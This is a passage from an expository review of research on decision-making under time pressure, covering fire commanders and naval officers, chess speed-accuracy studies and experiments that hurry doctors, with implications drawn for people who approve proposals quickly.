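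The time estimates also call for caution because they rely on memory and cover only the choice of action. The researchers acknowledge that the estimates leave out the time spent working out what was going on, which was often the most important part. So the study doesn't show that a commander can both understand an unfamiliar scene and decide what to do within a minute. Officers also found it hard to say how much time pressure they had been under, so the researchers mostly inferred it from the timeline.

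The team did not formally check whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way. Instead, colleagues reread and questioned each analysis. A later check of their coding methods found 87% to 94% agreement between coders. This suggests the coding was reliable, but it doesn't show that the officers remembered their decisions accurately.

The story of the burning house shows how much an account can vary, even within one report. In the main text, everyone was out before the floor collapsed. In the longer account in the appendix, the incident was ten years old and the officer was still inside when the floor fell. He had sent one man out for a break, the others thought the man was missing, and the officer stayed behind. He was at a window asking about the man when the floor of the next room collapsed, and he jumped out. Both versions include the sudden order to leave.

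People may also not know how they decide. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have little awareness of what influences their responses. Klein and colleagues gave several reasons for trusting the officers anyway:

- People tend to remember unusual events at work better than routine ones.
- The interviewers asked what officers had seen, heard and thought at particular moments, and didn't simply ask why they had acted.
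- The interviewers looked for comparisons between options first, and tried other explanations only when they found none.
- Officers firmly rejected options that the interviewers suggested they might have considered, so they weren't just being agreeable.
- Difficult incidents should contain more deliberation than ordinary ones, which would make recognition look rarer than it is.

These are good reasons to believe that the officers rarely compared options consciously, but the same account can fit more than one theory. Lipshitz (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, describes Israeli officers' written reports of decisions they had made under uncertainty. One could read the decisions as choices between alternatives, but it is at least as plausible to read them as matching an action to a situation, or as answering objections to an action already chosen.

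The officers may also have compared options too quickly to notice. Klein replies in his chapter in the same book that anyone who thinks so bears the burden of proof, and that people are unlikely to manage an analytical comparison in under a minute. A full analysis with scores and weights would certainly take longer, but in the fireground study, five of the ten comparisons outside the pumping station took less than a minute. Klein and colleagues were more cautious in their original report, saying that the interviews had generated hypotheses and were not firm evidence for the model.

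### Later studies of firefighters, soldiers and naval officers

Klein's chapter also brings together results from later studies that used similar coding:

| Who decided | Decision points | Made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Fire commanders, original study | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
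| Trainee tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The share of decisions that experienced fire commanders made without comparing options fell from 80% in the original study to 58% in the second. According to Klein, this was because the original study included trivial decisions, while the second counted only non-routine ones. The well-known 80% is therefore too high for the decisions people worry about most. But 58% may be a little low, because the coders classed a decision as analytical if there was any sign that someone had contrasted two options, even briefly.

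Experts relied on recognition more than novices did, as the model predicts, but there were so few decisions that the difference (58% against 46%) could easily be chance. The tank platoon leaders, who were cadets in their first ten days of training, used recognition least of all the groups. The design engineers used it for 60% of difficult decisions even though they were under no time pressure, so their speed was their own choice. Wildfire commanders used it for 56% of decisions about fighting the fire, but only 39% of organisational ones, such as whether to relieve someone of command.

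There is less evidence on more senior army staff. Pascual and Henderson studied British command staff in simulated settings, and Klein reports that these staff also decided mostly by recognition.

Naval officers gave some of the most detailed evidence. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced people from US Navy cruisers equipped with Aegis, an air defence system. The interviews covered 14 real incidents and 183 decisions, 103 of them about what was happening rather than what to do. A fuller paper by Kaempf, Klein, Thordsen and Wolf followed in 1996. As Klein summarises it, the officers made 87% of the 103 diagnoses by matching features and 12% by building a story. Of the 78 decisions the team examined about what to do, officers adopted an action without deliberately evaluating it in 78%, imagined it being carried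 out in 18%, and compared options in only 4%.

If officers rarely evaluate the action, much depends on the diagnosis. Klein's 1993 report describes an incident in 1988, when an Aegis cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf. Two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and circled closer and closer. One then locked its fire-control radar onto the American ships, which would have justified shooting it down. The commander tried to imagine a pilot who meant to attack behaving this way and couldn't. The pilots were flying in plain view and leaving their radars on even when their planes pointed away from him, although Iran was having trouble maintaining those radars. He concluded that they were harassing him.

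The commander also prepared in case he was wrong to hold fire. He broke the radar locks, sent radio warnings, told his crew to watch for the sudden turn a pilot makes after firing a missile, and chose a distance at which he would shoot. The fighters eventually left, but Klein comments that nobody can say whether holding fire was right. Later that year, in the same waters, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the *Vincennes*, mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

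Video can remove some of the dependence on memory. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) had first-person footage from real incidents attended by UK fire services coded independently, and also used it to help commanders recall what they had been thinking. The commanders departed markedly from the decision models behind official guidance. Cardiff University's *Improving decision-making in the emergency services* adds that they relied on instinct and on their experience of similar situations. These findings are valuable support for the earlier interviews because they come from a different team and a better record of events. However, a helmet camera can't film the options a commander considered and rejected, so evidence about those still relies on what commanders say.

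Groups may not consider many options either. Wilkinson (2020), in *Understanding how groups make strategic decisions in emergencies*, analysed film of senior emergency officials handling simulated disasters. Such groups are supposed to identify options under the official UK model, but none of them considered alternatives often. This makes it less likely that the chiefs at the pumping station compared options just because they were in a group, though simulations are weak evidence of how people decide during a week at a real oil tank fire.

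### When commanders judged other people's proposals

Some commanders in the fireground study had to accept or refuse a colleague's judgement, though none picked from options that someone else supplied.

At a fire in a converted mansion, a chief could hear the roof giving way and ordered a lieutenant out of the attic. The lieutenant called down that he had a good spot. The chief let him stay, as long as he went no further. Just then something fell, and the lieutenant's helmet came flying down the stairs. The chief and two others climbed what remained of the staircase to rescue him and found him unhurt. The roof collapsed soon after everyone left the building. The chief had already judged the attic unsafe, and the lieutenant's reply gave him no reason to change his mind.

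At a factory fire, a commander was too slow to accept a captain's warning from the roof that the fire was getting out of hand and the roof was becoming dangerous. The commander didn't know that a much larger wing lay behind the part of the building he could see. The captain, who wasn't used to working with him, felt that the commander wasn't taking the report seriously and climbed down to repeat it face to face. At another fire, a commander accepted his crews' judgement that an apartment was too dangerous without checking it himself. Klein and colleagues say that commanders generally learn to rely on their captains and lieutenants like this. This reliance saves time, but the quality of the approval depends on the commander knowing whom to trust.

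An approver also works in a different order from the commander in the recognition-primed model, whose understanding of the situation suggests the action. An approver may see the proposed action first and have to work backwards to the situation in the time left. They can still imagine the action being carried out, but if they know only what is in the proposal, they may make the same mistakes as the proposer about why it would work.

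Klein and colleagues predicted in 1988 that under time pressure, decision aids that supply options would either go unused or make performance worse, while aids that help people understand the situation would improve it. They didn't test this. Klein's 1993 report illustrates the second kind of aid with a simulated flight that had a fuel leak. All three flight engineers who took part detected the leak from their gauges. But the gauges showed only how much fuel was left, not how fast it was being lost, so none of them noticed when the leak stopped, and the pilots went on dealing with it.

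## Chess and sport: fast decisions that can be scored

Klein and colleagues could describe how fire commanders decided, but they couldn't score the decisions. Chess decisions are much easier to score because tournaments and websites record every move, and often how long it took, and a computer can judge how good each move was. Players also have an Elo rating, a number that rises when they win and falls when they lose. Beginners are below 1000, most grandmasters are at about 2500 or higher, and very few people have ever passed 2800. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points per game, counting a draw as half a point.

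### How researchers score a move

Chess programs, known as engines, now play far better than any human. Sunde and colleagues used Stockfish 14, which had an estimated rating of 3544 when the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2856. Engines evaluate a position in pawns, so +1 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Researchers score a move by comparing the evaluation after the best available move with the evaluation after the player's move. If the best move would have kept an advantage of 0.8 pawns and the player's move leaves only 0.2, the move lost 0.6 pawns, or 60 centipawns.

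Researchers define a blunder, or bad mistake, in different ways. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst generally counted moves that lost at least 1.5 pawns. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) counted only moves that turned a theoretical win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Blunder rates based on different definitions aren't comparable.

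In classical chess, players have about three minutes per move on average. Each player gets roughly 15 to 30 minutes for an entire rapid game, three to five minutes for a blitz game, and one or two minutes for a bullet game.

### The dispute over recognition and search

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that world-class players didn't consider many more moves than weaker experts, but turned to the promising ones much sooner. He wrote that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. William Chase and Herbert Simon argued in 1973 that masters do this by recognising thousands of familiar patterns of pieces. Dennis Holding disagreed and thought skill came mainly from searching ahead through possible moves and evaluating the results.

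Researchers can test whether chess masters rely mostly on recognition or on search by limiting their time. Recognition is much faster, so masters who rely mostly on it should still play well when hurried.

In 1988, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared the moves of three chess masters and three much weaker club players in fast and slow games. The masters' moves were about as good at roughly five seconds each as at two minutes, while the club players' moves got worse. This fitted the recognition-primed decision model, which Klein was then developing from his interviews with firefighters. But the study was tiny and relied on human ratings of the moves. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, point out that these ratings showed no difference between the two groups in the slow games, although the masters should have won nearly all of them. Ratings that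 didn't reflect such a large gap in skill could easily have failed to show a decline in the masters' play.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played national teams of four to eight strong opponents at once. He had much less time per move than usual, and his performance fell from an Elo rating of about 2750 to 2646. Gobet and Simon considered this drop small, but critics replied that it would have moved the best player in the world to about 60th place. Under the Elo formula, a player at the higher rating would score about 65% against one at the lower rating. Gobet later added four more matches in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* and reported a median of 2682, but half of the results spanned more than 200 points, so the size of the drop is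 quite uncertain.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess engine to compare grandmasters' classical games with rapid games between the same players. They found 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical play and 6.85 in rapid play, where the players had less than 30 seconds per move. They called the decline in quality "definite and substantial". Gobet replied that the players had lost more than five-sixths of their thinking time but made only 36.5% more blunders, or about one extra blunder every 550 moves. He argued that such a large cut in time should have caused more blunders if search were the key to their skill.

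That argument is inconclusive because search has diminishing returns. Suppose a player considers three replies at every step. Looking one step further then takes about three times as long, so a sixfold cut in time shortens the search by fewer than two steps. A player who relied entirely on search might therefore also lose only a modest amount of accuracy.

Gobet makes a stronger point about the measure. Top players lose more games through an accumulation of small errors than through blunders, and a count of blunders misses the small errors. Vidulich and Tsang included them. They took 20 grandmasters who had played both a classical and a blitz tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 or 1999, and compared 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. Here an error is any move that the engine could improve on:

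| | Classical | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Eighteen of the 20 did worse in blitz. Their average loss in blitz was about the same as the losing side's in the classical games (0.39 pawns). So even the world's best players play considerably worse when hurried, although they still play far better than most people could with all day to think.

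Studies of whole games give mixed evidence on how much chess skill depends on having time to think. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that players' rankings in blitz tournaments closely matched their ordinary ratings, which accounted for 64% to 81% of the variance. But rankings would stay the same if everyone got worse by a similar amount, so this result doesn't show how much worse anyone played at speed. Van Harreveld and colleagues (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that ratings predicted results less well as time limits got tighter, both online and in world championship matches. Stronger players seem to lose part of their advantage when they have less time to think.

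Even a blitz game leaves some room for search. Chang and Lane found in 2016 that strong players with five minutes for a whole game sometimes spent more than a minute and a half on one move. They could do this because they had played other moves almost instantly.

Gobet says nobody disputes that players use both recognition and search. The disagreement is over which matters more, and the evidence on hurried play doesn't settle it. Skill and time both help, which is the more useful finding for someone who has to decide quickly.

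### What experts can judge in five seconds

The best evidence on first impressions comes from *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, saw 56 positions for five seconds each. They rated each position on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The researchers measured how many steps each rating was from a chess engine's evaluation.

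Candidate masters were off by 1.58 steps on average and world-class players by 1.17. Skill explained 44% of the variance in error, and the better players took no longer to answer. Across all groups, the average error was smaller on positions with fewer pieces (1.31 steps) than on crowded ones (1.50). This suggests that players build up their understanding piece by piece, even if it feels immediate.

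These are strong results for a glance, but the judgements weren't very accurate. The researchers used eight positions for each step of the scale, so someone who called every position equal would have been off by 1.71 steps on average. Candidate masters did only slightly better. The task is the closest thing in chess to approving a proposal, because the player judges a position without having to find a move. If world-class players are off by more than a step after five seconds, a quick look at a complicated request probably isn't enough for most approvers.

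More time does improve experts' choices. Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes per position and asked them to think aloud. The players' final choices were better than the first moves they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players, with an average rating of 2194, kept their first move 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones. Chassy and colleagues object that players typically spend two or three minutes familiarising themselves with the position before they propose a move, so the first move mentioned may not be a snap judgement. If so, players gain more from thinking than the study shows.

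### When players choose to be fast and when the clock forces them

Vidulich and Tsang also studied 11 world championship matches involving seven champions, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov. The matches are especially useful for comparing self-chosen and imposed speed because each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and then got another hour.

The champions spent more than six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two on moves 36 to 40. Their average loss per move rose steadily from move 21 to move 40. When they received the extra hour, they slowed down and their play improved sharply. Tiredness can't explain this pattern, since the improvement came later in the game.

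For most of the game, moves that took less than a minute were better than slower ones. The champions chose to play quickly when they saw a good move. But on moves 36 to 40, the fast moves were worse. Fast moves were also much worse when the player had five minutes or less before the deadline than when the player had more.

Part of the difference probably comes from the positions. Players with plenty of time can stop and think about difficult positions, but players short of time have to move quickly even in those. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a hurried move would have improved with more thought. Some fast moves may also follow a lot of thinking, because players can plan a reply while their opponent's clock is running.

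Players made the fewest errors on fast moves, but those errors were the largest, averaging more than a pawn. An approver who works the same way could have a good record on quick decisions and still make their worst mistakes on them.

### Why faster moves can be better while time pressure is harmful

Sunde and colleagues found a similar pattern in 80,359 moves from 1,592 classical games between professionals rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which often come from memory, and counted a remaining move as best if it was the engine's first choice. Each extra minute of thinking went with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best move. The difference was 1.6 points after they adjusted for the complexity of the position, the time left on the clock, and the gap between the best two moves.

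As in the laboratory, players' slow decisions are mostly the hard ones, and an engine's measure of complexity can't fully capture what a human finds hard. The extra thinking itself doesn't make the moves worse.

Players were, however, slightly more likely to find the best move when they had more time left on the clock. Among moves with the same thinking time and similar measured difficulty, each extra minute left went with a 0.06 percentage point increase in that chance, or about 1.8 points for an extra half hour. The researchers suggest that players with more time may feel less stress or have less on their minds.

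Another possible explanation is that players short of time stop thinking too soon. If two players each think for three minutes, the one with an hour left probably stops because the answer has become clear, while the one with four minutes left may stop because time is running out. In the evidence accumulation model, the second player has accepted a lower threshold. The result fits the idea that imposed speed is harmful, but it doesn't show whether the harm comes from stress or from stopping too soon.

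Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, adjusted for the difficulty of positions in another way. They had an engine of roughly human strength play from the same positions as the professionals, then used a much stronger engine to judge both. The comparison therefore made allowance for positions that were hard for the weaker engine. Players with less time left still did worse by this standard, and faster moves were still better.

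Choosing the engine's top move is a demanding test because the second-best move may be almost as good. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that the team published an expanded study in May 2026, using the same test and adding more than 62,000 rapid moves and about 74,000 blitz moves.

### The same positions with different clocks

Ordinary players also get much worse when they run short of time. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, studied online bullet, blitz and rapid games, mostly between players rated from 1200 to 2500. These ranged from casual players to strong masters, but few were as good as the professionals in the previous studies. When players had more than half their time left, they took 4.5 seconds to move on average, and their average loss was 60 centipawns. When they had less than 5% left, they took 1.2 seconds, and their average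 loss was 136 centipawns.

But players usually run short of time late in the game, when the positions are different. To separate the effect of time from the effect of position, Dziwniel and Lu trained an AI model to imitate human moves, including mistakes, with the player's remaining time as an input. They then changed the remaining time while keeping the position the same.

In positions where people had less than 5% of their time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and the model on 11.4%. With a comfortable clock on the same boards, the model's blunder rate fell to 9.0%, so time pressure accounted for about a fifth of its blunders there. In a separate sample of boards, its blunder rate was 5.2% with a full clock and 8.8% with 2% of the time left. The gap between 9.0% and 5.2% when the model had ample time suggests that the time-trouble positions were also harder.

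This is useful evidence on the speed-accuracy trade-off, though it comes from a model's predictions. The model was trained on data from people who had rarely faced those late positions with plenty of time, so its predictions of what they would have done could be wrong.

*Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compares real moves from the same position under different time limits. It uses two positions that each came up more than 12,000 times in online games with limits of one to fifteen minutes per player. In the first position, the move ranked best by an engine's quick evaluation was still best after a deep search. In the second, a deep search found a better move, which raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

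Players with longer time limits chose better moves only in the second position, and the gains soon levelled off. Weaker players gained most, since the stronger ones already played well in the fastest games. Two positions are too few to generalise from, and the players chose their own time limits. Still, the study illustrates that extra time doesn't help a player whose first idea is already right, though it is hard to know in advance when that is the case.

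### Difficulty can matter more than time

Anderson and colleagues studied positions with at most six pieces. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for these positions, so the researchers could identify mistakes with certainty. They had 24.6 million decisions from amateurs playing online and 880,000 from top tournament players.

As a measure of difficulty, they used the share of legal moves that were blunders, which they called the blunder potential, β. Suppose a player is c times as likely to pick any given safe move as any given blunder. Their blunder rate is then

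blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

This formula fitted the data fairly well with c at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, it gives blunder rates of 6.3% for amateurs and 1% for top players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates rise to 37.5% and 8.3%. The top players blunder much less in both cases, but they blunder more often when nine in ten moves are blunders than the amateurs do when half are.

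The effect of time was smaller. In amateur games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate rose steeply in the last ten seconds but was nearly flat before that. Players rated in the 1500s blundered less with 8 to 12 seconds left than with over a minute left in positions where the blunder potential was 0.2 higher. The flat rate before the last ten seconds doesn't show that longer thinking is useless, because even a player with a minute left can't spend several minutes on a move.

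Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even compared with others facing the same position. Some players knew what to do and moved at once, while others had to work it out. An expert's hesitation can therefore be a warning sign of error, even on a case that colleagues find routine.

Extra time reduced blunders proportionally more for stronger players, whereas Kuperwajs and colleagues found that weaker players gained more. Both findings can be right. In an endgame with a hidden trap, a strong player may find it with ten more seconds. In a position that strong players solve almost at once, only weaker players have much room to improve.

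### Is the first idea usually the best?

The recognition-primed decision model predicts that an expert's first idea will usually be good enough to use. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) tested this by asking players to think aloud as they chose moves. The first moves the players thought of were much better than moves picked at random. This supports the model, but random moves are a weak comparison because many legal chess moves are terrible.

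In 2003, Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed handball players video scenes of attacks, stopped the picture, and asked for the first action that came to mind. The players then listed other options and chose the one they thought best. Their first options tended to be better than later ones, and players who came up with fewer options tended to make better final choices. Johnson and Raab proposed that experienced people under time pressure can do well with a simple rule they called Take-the-First.

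Players who list few options may be the ones who see the answer, so the result doesn't show that considering fewer options would help anyone decide better. The first action that comes to mind also depends on experience with similar situations.

In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) tested 34 chess players, who had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to add others and then four minutes to choose the best. Move quality fell from the first option to the third. The strongest group played equally well with and without time pressure, but weaker players did worse under pressure. Their play suffered most in tactical positions, where one concrete move can decide the game.

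But when Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the test with 92 generally weaker players in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), the first option was not significantly better than the later ones, and players kept it as their final choice only 37% of the time. Higher-rated players also listed more options, although the researchers had predicted fewer. The researchers conclude that Take-the-First becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill. That seems plausible, but both studies used the same four positions, and it would take many more positions to find the skill level at which it becomes reliable.

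### What chess leaves out

Chess players can see everything that matters on the board, but the commander at the factory fire couldn't see the larger wing behind the building. Being better at choosing between actions wouldn't have revealed it. Handball is a little closer to an emergency, since opponents can block a player's view or fake a pass, but the video test stopped the action and showed everyone the same view.

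Chess also involves no physical danger, so the chess results can't show how fear affects judgement. Champions playing for a title are under stress, but a bad move loses them a game, while fire commanders may have to decide as a roof is collapsing above their crew.

Most importantly for approvers, a chess player can trust what the board shows and spend all the available time choosing a move. The Patriot crew's screen, by contrast, showed a friendly jet as a missile.

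## Experiments that hurry doctors

Unlike chess players, doctors seldom see everything that matters. They have to work out what is wrong from signs that may be incomplete or misleading. Researchers have tested how well they do this in a hurry, mostly with written cases whose correct diagnosis is known. Mason, Locke and colleagues (2020) reviewed this research in *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* and found that hurried doctors made many more mistakes in some experiments but did as well as unhurried doctors in others. Differences in how much time the hurried doctors actually lost explain much of this conflict.

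### Experiments that found harm

*The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents* (ALQahtani, 2021) reports three experiments in Riyadh with residents, doctors training in a specialty. In the best known, first published in 2016, 42 residents each diagnosed eight written cases on a computer. In one case, a man with a long history of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, developed severe bloody diarrhoea after six days on an antibiotic. The correct diagnosis was pseudomembranous colitis, a bowel infection that antibiotics can set off. Someone reading quickly might blame his old disease, or the holiday three months earlier on which several fellow travellers fell ill.

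After each case, the computer told 23 of the residents that they were falling behind schedule, however fast they had been. There was no time limit. These residents spent an average of 96 seconds per case and scored 33%. The other 19, who were told nothing about time, spent an average of 152 seconds and scored 51%. A partly correct diagnosis earned half a mark.

A later experiment used the same method with 75 residents. The hurried residents took 86 seconds per case and scored 44%, while the others took 182 seconds and scored 53%. Afterwards, ALQahtani's team asked everyone which other diagnoses had crossed their minds. The hurried residents listed 0.37 plausible alternatives per case, compared with 0.51 for the others. They also reported more stress, but stress had no clear link with the number of alternatives, which suggests that the hurry itself narrowed their thinking. But the residents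 listed these alternatives from memory, and the analysis didn't test whether having fewer of them led to the errors.

Hurrying can also cause fully qualified specialists to make more mistakes. In a pilot study, five hospital radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, and another 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. Together they made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse. The group was tiny, but the study compared each radiologist's hurried work with their own normal work.

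*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* also reports a big effect, but the result is harder to interpret. The 109 participants, 85 of them final-year medical students, answered 16 questions from their own knowledge and then again after searching the medical literature. One question asked whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago could start nicotine replacement therapy. After searching, participants got 64.7% of questions right under low time pressure and 41.0% under high.

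However, the researchers sorted the answers by how rushed participants said they had felt, rather than by the time limit of three, six or nine minutes. Hard questions take longer and produce more wrong answers, so sorting this way can make hurrying look more harmful than it is. Before searching, with no time limit, participants got 36.1% right on the questions where they later felt little pressure and 30.7% right on those where they later felt rushed. Searching raised the first score by 28.6 percentage points and the second by only 10.3, leaving a gap of almost 24 points. A rushed search probably helps less, but that gap is likely to overstate the effect of the hurry. Participants who felt rushed were also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one.

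### Experiments that found no difference

Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, tested second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. According to Mason and colleagues, 204 doctors took part. One group was told to be quick but accurate, and saw a timer. The other was told to be thorough and consider all the data. The second group took 30% more time per case but was no more accurate. Both groups got about 45% of the diagnoses right.

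*The influence of task demands and experience on diagnostic accuracy* (Monteiro, 2013) describes a similar experiment with 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians. Everyone had 20 cases to diagnose. The fast group had 30 minutes and the slow group had 45. The fast group took 55 seconds per case and the slow group 73, with no significant difference in accuracy. Experience made far more difference than speed. The emergency physicians got 70% of the cases right and the residents got 43%.

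In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) asked 39 emergency doctors, nearly all fully qualified, to diagnose a written case of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Some had only 62 seconds to read the case but unlimited time to type their three most likely diagnoses. The time limit had no statistically significant effect on whether they listed the embolism (P = 0.09). Among the 32 who listed it, the hurried doctors were more likely to put it first. Perhaps they settled on the most obvious diagnosis, which was correct in this case.

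The wording of the case had a clearer effect. Doctors who listed the embolism were much more likely to put it first if the case opened with the classic signs in familiar terms than if the same facts were scattered through the text. An approver who has time to read a request only once may depend similarly on how its author wrote it.

In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021), 117 residents worked at their own pace. They took 115 seconds on average to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 to reach a wrong one. They were quick when they found a case easy, as chess players are, so the result doesn't show that hurrying doctors is harmless.

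The experiment also provides some evidence on whether doctors know when to slow down. The residents wanted to look something up in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, which wasn't a significant difference. They were more confident on average when they were right, but the more confident residents were hardly any more accurate than the others.

Staal and colleagues had also tried to mislead the residents by first showing them similar cases with a different diagnosis. This mostly failed. When residents did give the misleading diagnosis, they took 115 seconds, the same as for correct ones, whereas their other errors took 136. Only 28 residents made such errors, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a quick answer is less reassuring when something in the case points to a wrong diagnosis.

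### How much time the doctors really lost

The table orders the experiments by how much the hurried doctors cut their time per case. It includes ALQahtani's earliest experiment, in which 37 residents saw from coloured bars that they were falling behind but got no written message to speed up.

| Experiment | Cut in time per case | Result without hurry | Result with hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALQahtani, 37 residents | 8% | 53.5% correct | 52.5% correct |
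| Norman and colleagues, 204 residents | 23% | about 45% correct | about 45% correct |
| Monteiro, 198 doctors | 25% | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| ALQahtani, 42 residents | 37% | 51% correct | 33% correct |
| Five radiologists | 50% | 10% major misses | 27% major misses |
| ALQahtani, 75 residents | 53% | 53% correct | 44% correct |

Doctors who gave up a quarter of their time or less did about as well as the others, but those who gave up more than a third did worse. As in the laboratory experiments, people who take plenty of time can give up some of it without doing much worse.

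A deadline also has to be short enough to matter. Monteiro's fast group had 30 minutes for 20 cases, or 90 seconds per case, but used only 55 seconds. Excluding the interruptions built into the experiment, they needed little more than 18 minutes in total, so the limit can't have forced many of them to stop early.

ALQahtani considers this explanation but doubts it, because Norman's fast group did speed up and still lost no accuracy. How much time is cut seems to matter more than whether any is cut. Still, the six experiments used different doctors and different cases, so the pattern could be a coincidence. A proper test would need several time limits for the same kind of case.

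In *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022) gave the same 11 cases to two sets of residents. The first set, who were in the middle of their exams and may have treated the task like one, took ten minutes per case and earned 47% of the available marks. The second set, who kept getting computer messages that they were behind, took 90 seconds per case and earned 40%, even though the marking was more generous. The two sets came from different specialties, so this isn't a fair test of hurrying, but taking nearly seven times as long seems to have improved scores only modestly.

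### Difficulty and seniority

ALQahtani prefers a different explanation, that hurrying does harm only when the case is moderately difficult and the doctor moderately experienced. This makes some sense, because nobody needs extra time for an obvious case, and extra time can't supply knowledge a doctor doesn't have. In the experiment with 37 residents, only one fully diagnosed a case of septic shock, and more time would probably not have helped the rest.

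But difficulty doesn't explain the conflict very well. ALQahtani suggests that Norman's cases were so hard that extra time didn't help, since doctors got only about 45% of them right. Yet the unhurried residents in ALQahtani's experiments scored only 51% and 53%, so their cases were nearly as hard. Monteiro's emergency physicians got 70% right, so their scores could have fallen a lot if hurrying did harm.

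ALQahtani also reanalysed the four hardest cases from the experiment with 42 residents. The difference between the groups was smaller for these cases and no longer statistically significant (P = 0.08). ALQahtani reports that it disappeared, but it still accounted for 8% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% for all eight cases.

The evidence that seniority protects hurried doctors from error is also weak. ALQahtani found no clear effect of hurrying among the more experienced half of the 42 residents, but that was only about 20 people. The radiologists were fully qualified and still missed more when they read at double speed, and chess grandmasters play worse in blitz.

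### What a small study can miss

A study can fail to find a difference because none exists, or because it has too few participants to detect one. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and statisticians usually aim for 80%.

ALQahtani's experiment with 42 residents shows how this works. The residents' scores varied a lot within each group, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. With 23 people in one group and 19 in the other, the smallest loss of accuracy that the study had an 80% chance of detecting was

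2.8 × 21 × √(1/23 + 1/19) ≈ 18 points.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. The study found a loss of 18 points, which is about the smallest effect it could reliably detect.

Suppose the true loss in accuracy is 9 percentage points, as the experiment with 75 residents found. That is about one extra mistake in every 11 cases, which most patients would consider serious. A study of 42 doctors would find a statistically significant difference only about 28% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, researchers would need about 85 doctors in each group.

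Small studies can also overstate harm. With 42 doctors, a difference must be about 13 points to count as significant. If the true loss is 9 points, every study of this size that finds significant harm will overstate it by at least 40%. This may partly explain why ALQahtani found a loss of 18 points in the smaller experiment and 9 in the larger one, even though the residents in the larger one cut their time by more.

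Sample size is a good explanation for Monick and Zhang's result. They say they had too few doctors, and each doctor gave only one usable answer because hardly anyone identified the disease in the second case. Sample size doesn't explain the result from Norman and colleagues. If scores varied as much in their study as in ALQahtani's, 204 doctors in two equal groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 8 points. They probably had the same chance of detecting a smaller loss, because each doctor's average over many cases is steadier than an average over the eight cases in ALQahtani's study.

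A loss of three percentage points could still have gone unnoticed, and for someone who makes a thousand decisions a month, that would mean 30 extra mistakes. Researchers can conclude that hurrying makes no difference only if the likely range of effects excludes any loss large enough to matter. In the experiment with 37 residents, the hurried group scored 25% on the complex cases and the unhurried group scored 26%, but with so few participants, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 12.

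### What written cases leave out

A written case gives the doctor a history, examination findings and test results that someone else has already collected. In a clinic, a hurried doctor might forget to ask about antibiotics or skip examining the patient's abdomen. The experiments can't detect these mistakes, so they may underestimate the harm of hurrying. Like a doctor reading a written case, an approver who reads only a summary of a proposed action relies on information that someone else collected.

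Filmed patients are a little more realistic. Mason and colleagues describe an experiment in which 25 physicians watched recorded consultations and then filled in a form about each patient. They did worse when they had less time for the form.

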